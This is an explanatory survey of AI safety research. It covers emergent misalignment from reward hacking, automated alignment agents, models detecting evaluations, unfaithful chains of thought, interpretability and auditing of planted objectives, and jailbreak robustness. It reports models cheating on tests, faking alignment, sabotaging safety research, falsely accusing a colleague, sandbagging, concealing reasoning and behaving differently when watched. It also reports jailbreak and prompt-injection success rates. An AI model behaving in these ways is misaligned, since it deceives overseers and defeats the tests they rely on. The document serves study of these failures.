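Developers do not set out to train commercial models on sabotaged code, but they do accidentally reward models for exploiting loopholes in their tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that this can also cause emergent misalignment. They taught models about loopholes through prompts or made-up documents, then trained them on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where the loopholes worked. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned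 to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The training had not directly rewarded any of these behaviours.

Outsiders do not have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. When the prompt included hints about the loopholes, all four learned to cheat under most settings. With the documents alone, only the Olmo models learned to cheat. The table gives the rates of misaligned behaviour for those Olmo runs. In the "frame a colleague" test, the model can gain influence by falsely accusing a human of breaking a rule.

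| Model and run | Average of six tests | "Frame a colleague" | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

One scenario accounts for most of the misalignment in three of the four runs. Golechha and colleagues also trained controls on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. The increase in misalignment relative to these controls was clear for the 32B model but less clear for the 7B model, because the 7B control had also become slightly more misaligned. In the runs with hints, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but hardly became more misaligned. Reward hacking was therefore much easier to reproduce than wider misalignment.

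Jose and Stastny got a more consistent effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 coding problems and made some of the tests wrong, so that correct programs would fail and programs that cheated would pass. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time. These runs reached misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, while runs where the model never learned to cheat showed no comparable increase.

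*Inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt states that reward hacking is acceptable in this case, prevented most of this. The models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Cheating seems to spread into other bad behaviour partly because of what it normally implies, and the prompt seems to remove that implication. The method isn't dependable yet, since Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in their models.

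Jose and Stastny then tried to teach a model the same message in advance, using about 56,000 made-up documents. When questioned, the model described reward hacking favourably and stood by this view under pressure. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55, worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its answers about reward hacking did not reliably indicate how later training would change it.

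### Reducing measurable failures

Developers can train against a failure if they can measure it, and AI agents can now do much of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours in total. The rules barred the agents from using test data or copying a stronger model's answers.

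A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. For example, a method that raises a model from 40 to 91 per cent on a test closes 51 of the 60 missing points, or 85 per cent. The agents had three to five tests for each failure and tried to maximise the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. This discourages methods that suit only one test. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 per cent.

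For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent. The comparison was uneven because the humans had up to eight hours and one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so was partly due to luck. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method to try for a better score, but none of those attempts became a reported result.

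In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce known failures with few resources. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that encourages reward hacking. They checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and their tests only approximate real use. The method also cannot address a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Using a benchmark this way is like adding levels to the training in CoinRun. It can rule out a wrong goal that fails on those levels, but not one that fails only elsewhere.

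*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating alignment research could lead developers to believe a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the research agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The danger is greatest for questions whose answers people can't easily check, and Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided such questions.

### Are the tests too contrived?

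Much of the evidence on misalignment comes from scenarios that researchers wrote to provoke it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach apes language, warns that striking anecdotes can give a false impression of how a model usually behaves. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports that the first versions of its tests typically produced no bad behaviour, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. Tests made this way can show that a safeguard can fail, but they are a poor basis for explaining misalignment or estimating how common it is, because the researchers selected the conditions that produce it. Models may also recognise an artificial scenario as a test and act differently in real use.

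Barzdukas and colleagues reply that an artificial example can still prove that something is possible. CoinRun is a simple game, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a correct reward is enough to teach the intended goal. Controls answer another part of the objection. If the same scenario provokes bad behaviour only after a certain kind of training, the scenario alone can't be the cause. Neither reply establishes how often the behaviour occurs, and the drop from 20 to 6 per cent on questions fixed in advance suggests that the critics are right to distrust the headline figures for emergent misalignment.

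The objection is much weaker for reward hacking. The developers of MiMo came across it while trying to train a useful model, and METR found it while trying to measure how capable a model was. For rarer and more serious behaviour, *Scheming in the wild* (2026) proposes looking for incidents in real use instead of inventing scenarios. These incidents are realistic by definition, but public reports rarely include how many similar tasks went well, so they can't show how often the behaviour occurs either.

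## Can researchers tell why an AI system made a decision?

Researchers can sometimes tell why an AI system made a decision. They have traced individual answers to a rhyme the model chose in advance, a sum it worked out before a tool ran, and a batch of faulty training data. But no current method can show that a model has no hidden objective. In a comparison of 13 sets of auditing tools, the three best did not involve examining the model's internals.

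Researchers want to examine an AI system's internal workings because its behaviour alone can fail to show why it made a decision. In a trial, an agent that always repairs the online shop's code properly looks the same as one that does so only when it detects a test. Goal misgeneralisation can stay hidden for the same reason.

### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, was already common in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which nine leading models judged whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. The models guessed "test" too often.

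A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and if its behaviour does change, it can look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test at OpenAI and in similar real work. The test measured whether coding agents respect warnings they come across. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

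The likely reason is that many of them misjudged what the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they identified the right purpose, but in only 22.8 per cent when they mistook it for a test of resistance to prompt injection, presumably because an agent that takes a warning for an attacker's trick will ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen checked this by telling models different things about the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered the rate substantially. They matched tests to real tasks only roughly, and six models are too few to settle how large the gap usually is.

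In other studies, awareness of being tested made models look safer. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models such as o3 to avoid covert misbehaviour, and the rate fell from about 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The researchers also showed that recognising a test lowered the rate, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests. Since awareness can raise or lower a score, developers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

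More realistic tests help only for a while. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures. Infobae reports that OpenAI found each generation of models better than the last at detecting tests, using clues such as inconsistent replies from simulated tools. Even tests that replay real conversations can contain such clues.

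Anthropic's models show a similar trend. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also looks for signs that a model is aware of a test but doesn't say so. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal evidence connects this awareness to a choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices made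 the model look better or worse, or by how much.

In a small experiment on that question, also published on LessWrong as *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Models could infer the benchmark's purpose as well as its existence from the line, so the result may fit with OpenAI's. The work covered one task over a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

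Evaluation awareness also affects decisions about whether to release a model. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie these decisions to risk thresholds and rely on evaluations to judge whether a model has reached one.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reading it is the easiest way to look for why a model made a decision, and it often works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites research in which agents that hacked their reward often wrote openly in their reasoning about doing so. A monitor that read the reasoning caught far more of them than one that saw only their actions.

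However, a chain of thought is text the model has produced, and it can omit what drove the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. In some runs, the prompt also contained a line of code that gave a reward for even numbers. Without that line, the model always gave an odd number, but with it the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The researchers could tell that the line mattered because removing it changed the answers, but someone who read only the model's explanation would not have known. The effect is brittle on this prompt, but one clear case shows that such an omission can happen.

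Training can make the problem worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that if developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide information in innocent-looking text. Models can already learn basic codes of this kind. As of 2025, researchers did not know whether reinforcement learning for reasoning generally makes a model's written reasoning more or less accurate.

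### A probe, worked by hand

Researchers examine a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing an input, so that they don't have to rely on what it writes. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every word the model processes. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that uses these numbers to detect one property, such as whether the model is in a test.

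Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Suppose a tiny model has only two, and researchers record them for two texts from tests and two from real use:

| Text | Activation | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Test A | (3, 1) | 7 |
| Test B | (5, 1) | 13 |
| Real use A | (1, 2) | −1 |
| Real use B | (1, 4) | −5 |

The average activation is (4, 1) for the tests and (1, 3) for real use. Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, −2), so the probe multiplies the first number of an activation by 3 and the second by −2, then adds the results. Test A, for example, scores 3 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 7. The tests average 10 and the real texts −3, so the researchers set the threshold halfway between, at 3.5. A new text with the activation (4, 3) scores 12 − 6 = 6, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as a test.

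The probe might be detecting something else, such as chemistry if both test texts were about chemistry. Researchers can check this by changing the activation and watching what the model does, which is called *steering*. Adding (3, −2) to the activation for "Real use A" gives (4, 0), which scores 12. If the model then acts as it does in tests, the direction probably affects its behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* lists experiments in which researchers suppressed internal signs of evaluation awareness and looked at the effect in scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

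Probes are quick to run, but researchers have to decide in advance what to look for and collect labelled examples of it.

### Features and circuits

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that finds properties without researchers specifying them first. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called *features*, and rebuilds each activation by adding multiples of a few of them. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). The activation (6, 3) could be six times (1, 0) plus three times (0, 1), but training favours using few features, so the autoencoder would rebuild it as three times (2, 1). Researchers then look at the texts in which each feature is most active and give it a label, such as "rhymes" or "Russian". The dictionary can lack a feature for something the model represents, and the labels are a person's or another model's interpretation.

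Features show which concepts are active, but not how the model uses them. To learn how, researchers trace *circuits*, the chains of influence between features. One technique, the *attribution graph*, estimates how much each feature active on a prompt makes a particular answer more or less likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph to explain an odd answer from Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like an attempt to hide something. The graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had been active before the tool ran, and that it outweighed the feature for the tool's 92. The model had apparently already worked out the sum and used its own result.

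In Anthropic's best-known circuit-tracing result, from 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the second line began, even though the model produces one word at a time and would not need a rhyme until the end of that line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6, then changed the activation at the line break to replace the rabbit theme with a mouse theme. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The early representation therefore influences the rhyme, but it is probably only part of the plan, since the other attempts failed and some successful lines were garbled.

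Such findings are hard to generalise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of researchers who found the parts of a model that move names around in one kind of sentence, but could conclude little about what those parts do elsewhere. Explaining a computation directly from the weights would give more confidence, but nobody had done this for a full-size language model when the paper appeared.

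### Putting activations into words

The strongest new method of 2026 is the *natural language autoencoder*, which describes a model's activations in text that people can read. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so a description that loses too much information scores badly.

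Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the match by the *fraction of variance explained*. They divide the autoencoder's average squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. If the autoencoder's error is 3 and the guessing error is 10, the fraction is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Their autoencoder reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions still miss 20% to 40% of the variance.

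The method helped researchers solve a problem with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, as though the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired an English translation of a question with an answer in the original language.

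The method also picked up unspoken evaluation awareness, where the model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of it in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding, 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark and less than 1 per cent of ordinary Claude conversations. These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model actually recognises a test. The researchers checked 50 points in each response and counted the response if any of the descriptions mentioned a test, so checking more points would tend to raise the figure. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

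The descriptions can also be wrong, because training rewards them for how well the activation can be reconstructed from them, not for being true. One described a poem prompt as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in it. People can catch that error by reading the prompt, but they have no such text for checking claims about the model's reasons. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also generates hundreds of words or word fragments to describe each activation, which takes too much computation for monitoring a whole training run.

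### Can auditors find a planted objective?

Usually nobody knows a model's real reasons, so researchers sometimes train a model to have a particular reason and ask others to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it expected a *reward model* (a model that scores answers during training) to like, even if users would not. They first trained it on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as putting chocolate in recipes and not advising people to see a doctor. Then they trained it to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why.

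Several teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The teams that could search the training data found the objective, while the team without that access failed. This is encouraging for a developer that has kept its data, but less so for an outside auditor. It is also uncertain how well the approach would work on an objective that arose by accident, since the training data might contain no document that reveals it.

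Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI agent as the auditor. Without the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The researchers read activations from a part of the model where earlier work had located the objective, an advantage the agents would lack in a real audit. When the researchers trained the autoencoder on a later part, its descriptions didn't mention reward models.

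A test with only one planted objective may favour a particular tool by luck. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and each trained not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if at least one was correct. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with an ordinary chat window and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format in which the target had been trained to hide its behaviour.

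Tools that read or changed activations did worse. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from documents, the easiest kind to audit, but sparse autoencoders helped little with any kind. One form of steering, meant to make the target model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Some tools revealed useful evidence that the investigator overlooked or misread, so better investigators might get more out of them.

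*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that underperform on purpose, is another reason for caution. It used ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed. Several promising methods, including sparse autoencoders, were tested only after the auditors knew which models were underperforming on purpose.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

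Tools that find a planted behaviour may not explain an ordinary mistake. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore collected examples of unexpected behaviour in models' answers to a large set of mostly real user prompts. They judged an explanation by whether it helped predict what the model would do when the prompt changed.

One of their cases is a line of code, randomNum(10, 2), that picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. The result is between 2 and 11, but the model Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min". The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The researchers could therefore trace the mistake to the names without looking inside the model.

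Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI agent an answer and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would make a difference. Some agents could also use a tool that reads activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or *activation oracles*, which answer questions about an activation. None of the three improved the predictions. The text from the natural language autoencoders usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but it explicitly stated that one led to the other in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where a change mattered.

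This seriously limits the claim that such tools reveal why a model acted, though the agents' task was hard. They were allowed only to read activations, not to use steering or similar techniques that test causes directly. A tool can also be useful for suggesting explanations that researchers then test in other ways, as with the Russian answers.

### Why this is not like a security audit

A security auditor can often check a system against a written rule. If a hospital lets only a patient's own doctors open the patient's record, the auditor can inspect the list of permissions and try to open the record while logged in as someone else. For some software, engineers can even prove that a stated property holds.

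Nobody has a comparable rule for the inside of a language model. A developer could forbid features related to manipulation, but a good chatbot also has to represent how its answers affect people's beliefs, if only to avoid misleading them. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, most such features are likely to be harmless or useful, and the dangerous ones are likely to be hard to separate from them. Listing and inspecting every feature in a model would come closer to an audit, but the paper describes this as probably unachievable with current techniques.

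Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor also can't observe whether a model takes a scenario for a test. To check their measure of this awareness, they made prompts more realistic, and the measure generally fell. That is evidence that it tracks awareness, but it doesn't establish what level should count as a pass. Google DeepMind researchers concluded in 2025 that interpretability was still very far from providing enough confidence to be a main part of the case for releasing a model.

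## Does an AI system hold up under unusual or hostile inputs?

Robustness, a system's ability to keep working when its inputs change, is a concern of both AI safety and security. Safety researchers tend to worry about *natural distribution shift*, where the world differs from the training data but nobody is trying to cause a failure. For example, fog might hide part of a road sign, or a hospital might buy a new scanner. Security researchers tend to worry about deliberate attacks, where an adversary looks for an input that makes the system fail and then uses it.

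Larger models usually cope better with natural shifts in their inputs. AI systems have a worse record against skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, by December 2025, government testers had got past the safeguards of every system they had tried, although the best-defended ones took hours to break instead of minutes.

### Three formulas for risk

Researchers express these risks as averages of a *loss*, a number that says how bad an answer is.

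- Average risk: E[L(f(x), y)], where x and y come from P
- Risk under distribution shift: E[L(f(x), y)], where x and y come from Q
- Adversarial risk: E[max L(f(x + d), y)], where x and y come from P and max picks the worst d in S

Here x is an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, and y is the right answer. The model is f, and f(x) is its answer. L is the loss, which in the simplest case is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. E is the expected value, an average weighted by how often each input occurs. P is the mix of inputs the developers expect, and Q is the different mix the system receives in use. In the last formula, d is a change to the input and S is the set of changes an attacker may make.

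Suppose a car's camera misreads 1 per cent of signs in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog. If the developers expect fog in 10 per cent of pictures, they will calculate an average risk of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, or 2.9 per cent. On a coast where half the pictures are foggy, the same camera has an average risk of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.105, or 10.5 per cent.

Now suppose somebody can make one of three small changes to any sign. Each change fools the camera on 5 per cent of signs, and no sign is vulnerable to more than one of them. Apart from the mistakes the camera makes anyway, a change picked at random causes an error 5 per cent of the time, while an attacker who picks the best change for each sign succeeds 15 per cent of the time. With 20 such changes, a random one would still cause an error 5 per cent of the time, but the attacker would succeed every time.

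Adversarial risk therefore depends heavily on S. For photographs, researchers can define S precisely, for instance by limiting how much each pixel's colour may change. S is much harder to define for a chatbot, because users can type anything.

### System A and system B

The choice of formula can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each input, while system B always fails on one input in a million and never fails on the rest.

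| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a million ordinary inputs | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance of failure per attempt, if the attacker knows B's bad input | 1 in 1,000 | certain |
| Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 random guesses | 63% | 0.1% |

On average, B is a thousand times better, but an attacker who can find the bad input can make it fail every time. The attacker gains nothing by choosing the input to A, because no input is worse than any other.

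In the last row, however, someone who can only guess will do much better against A, since 1,000 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A company could protect A by limiting the number of attempts, but a limit would not protect B once an attacker knew the bad input. B's safety depends on how hard that input is to find. Attackers usually search more skilfully than by guessing at random, and one who finds the input can share it.

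### Why a single break counts for so much in security

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains why safety researchers have tended to use averages and security researchers to use the worst case. Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so with enough data, engineers can estimate how often common faults occur, though a rare disaster may still surprise them. Attackers change their methods in response to the defence and aim for its weakest point, so past failure rates are a poor guide to what they will do next.

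The same difference affects how researchers judge a remedy. Suppose a hospital's chatbot invents a drug dose in one answer out of 200, and a new filter catches nine in ten of these errors. Patients now see an invented dose in one answer out of 2,000. Then somebody finds a wording that always gets past the filter. If the filter was meant to stop attackers, it has failed, because the next attacker can use the same wording. But patients who ask ordinary questions still see only a tenth as many invented doses as before.

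Qi and colleagues therefore recommend judging a measure separately against accidents and against attacks. They cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks and Dietterich in which a defence that attackers could bypass still made image models substantially more robust to common corruptions. An organisation might discard a cheap measure like this if it considers only attackers, or mistake it for protection against them if it considers only accidents.

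Some cases fall between the two. People sometimes provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, as users of Microsoft's Tay did in 2016. Their inputs are hostile, but they are not professional attackers, and a developer should expect many such people among ordinary users.

### Training against the worst case

*Adversarial training* tries to minimise adversarial risk. Madry and colleagues published a classic version in 2017, which looks for the weights that minimise E[max L(f(x + d), y)]. During training, a search looks for the change d that does the most damage when added to the input x, and the model learns to withstand it.

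The training program takes an example and searches the set of changes S for the one that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed example. Ordinary training skips the search and uses the original example. The program has to keep searching throughout training, because a change that caused an error earlier may no longer do so, and the new weights may have new weaknesses.

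The search is the weak point of the method because a program can rarely try every change in S. It trains the model on the worst change it finds, which may not be the worst one possible. So a model can do very well against the attack used in training but badly against a different one.

OpenAI uses an automated attacker to train its models in this way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which half the hostile prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra refused 98.2 per cent of the prompts about the most severe biological dangers, compared with 10.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap exaggerates the progress because the attackers had written the prompts to fool older models. Even so, such a high score on prompts that came partly from an unfamiliar attacker is good evidence that the training generalised.

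A system that resists almost every attack can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In one of OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts, up from 96.23 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 19 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.9979^100), and about an 88 per cent chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small risks add up.

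For this reason, OpenAI also reports stricter scores for some tests, in which a model passes only if it resists every one of a set number of attempts by an attacker. In a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a company that lets an agent handle its payments might still find 8.5 per cent too high.

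More refusals can also make a model less useful. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra answered only 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent for Sol. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure, so a claim about robustness means little unless it also reports how often the model answers harmless requests.

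### How long safeguards last against experts

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a system give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute found at least one universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by late 2025. The jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

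All these systems failed by a strict pass-or-fail standard, but some took experts much longer to break than others. In one leading system, an expert found and used a public weakness in 10 minutes. In another, released six months later, this took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Both tests concerned biological misuse, an area that developers defend more heavily than most.

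Elsewhere, protection is much weaker. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the UK AI Security Institute, reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who has the weights can disable the safeguards, and the developer can't fix copies that other people already have. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the institute reported that this worked well for open models of proteins, but that the protection might not survive further training.

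Later systems have shown the same pattern. In 2026 the institute's testers got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. That July, OpenAI published the results of several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, and in every round the institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak before the release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

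OpenAI had also searched for weaknesses itself, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The best universal jailbreak it found succeeded in 10 per cent of test tasks at first and in none after the company added further defences. That result covers only one jailbreak, and the institute's testers found others. Four private testing firms later found no jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. This is encouraging, but OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this type.

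These times do not form a clear trend. The testers examined different systems and subjects. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave them inside information that a real attacker would lack, so an outsider might need longer. But a popular system can face thousands of outsiders, and only one has to succeed and publish the result. The expert time needed can also fall suddenly when somebody automates the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

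The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

### Are larger models harder to attack?

Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its *work factor*. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models by counting the calculations an attacker's computers must perform. The study ran three kinds of attack, which need very different amounts of computation, on ten small open models. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests for which an attack succeeded within ten attempts on three sizes of one model, Qwen2.5.

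| Weights in the model | Cheapest attack | Mid-priced attack | Most expensive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 98% | 97% | 81% |
| 7 billion | 94% | 97% | 73% |

Larger models were more resistant to the attack that takes the most computation, but hardly more resistant to the other two. An attacker with limited computing power would use one of those instead. For the attack that takes the most computation, succeeding on half the requests took 20 times as many calculations on the largest model as on the smallest. Much of that increase is unrelated to resistance, because the largest model has 14 times as many weights and each attempt on it takes far more computation whether or not it succeeds.

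Safety training had mixed effects too. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The success rate of the mid-priced attack was lower against the safety-trained version, falling from 98 to 75 per cent, and that of the cheapest attack fell only from 86 to 83 per cent. But the success rate of the most expensive attack rose from 36 to 67 per cent. A developer who had tested only the mid-priced attack would have missed this increase.

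Other studies of size disagree, partly because they measure different things. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) examined how much tampering 21 language models could withstand when learning a task from examples in the prompt. It reports that robustness rose with capacity among models that could do the task, though in one comparison a model with 3 billion weights slightly outperformed one with 7 billion. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers reward models of three sizes. The middle one, with 3 billion weights, was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack worked better as model size increased.

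For leading commercial systems, the best evidence comes from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute compared each model's resistance with its score on a difficult science test, a measure of ability rather than size. Ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (an R² of 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit). The institute concludes that protection depends mostly on how much work a company puts into building and testing its defences. A more capable model may be easier to exploit if the software that monitors it has not also improved.

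*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) examined search models that match a query to relevant documents. Without adversarial training, the models' robustness to attack had no simple relationship to their size, but after adversarial training, robustness improved smoothly with size. Extra capacity seems to help a model learn a defence, but only when the model is given adversarial training.

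### Unusual inputs without an attacker

Even without special training, larger versions of the same search models tended to cope better with natural shifts. Image models show a similar pattern. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports failure rates of nearly 50 per cent for small models and less than 15 per cent for the largest. Despite the title, most of the tests used random noise, partly covered pictures and other changes not tailored to the model being tested, so the results are better evidence of how models handle accidental changes than of how they withstand attacks.

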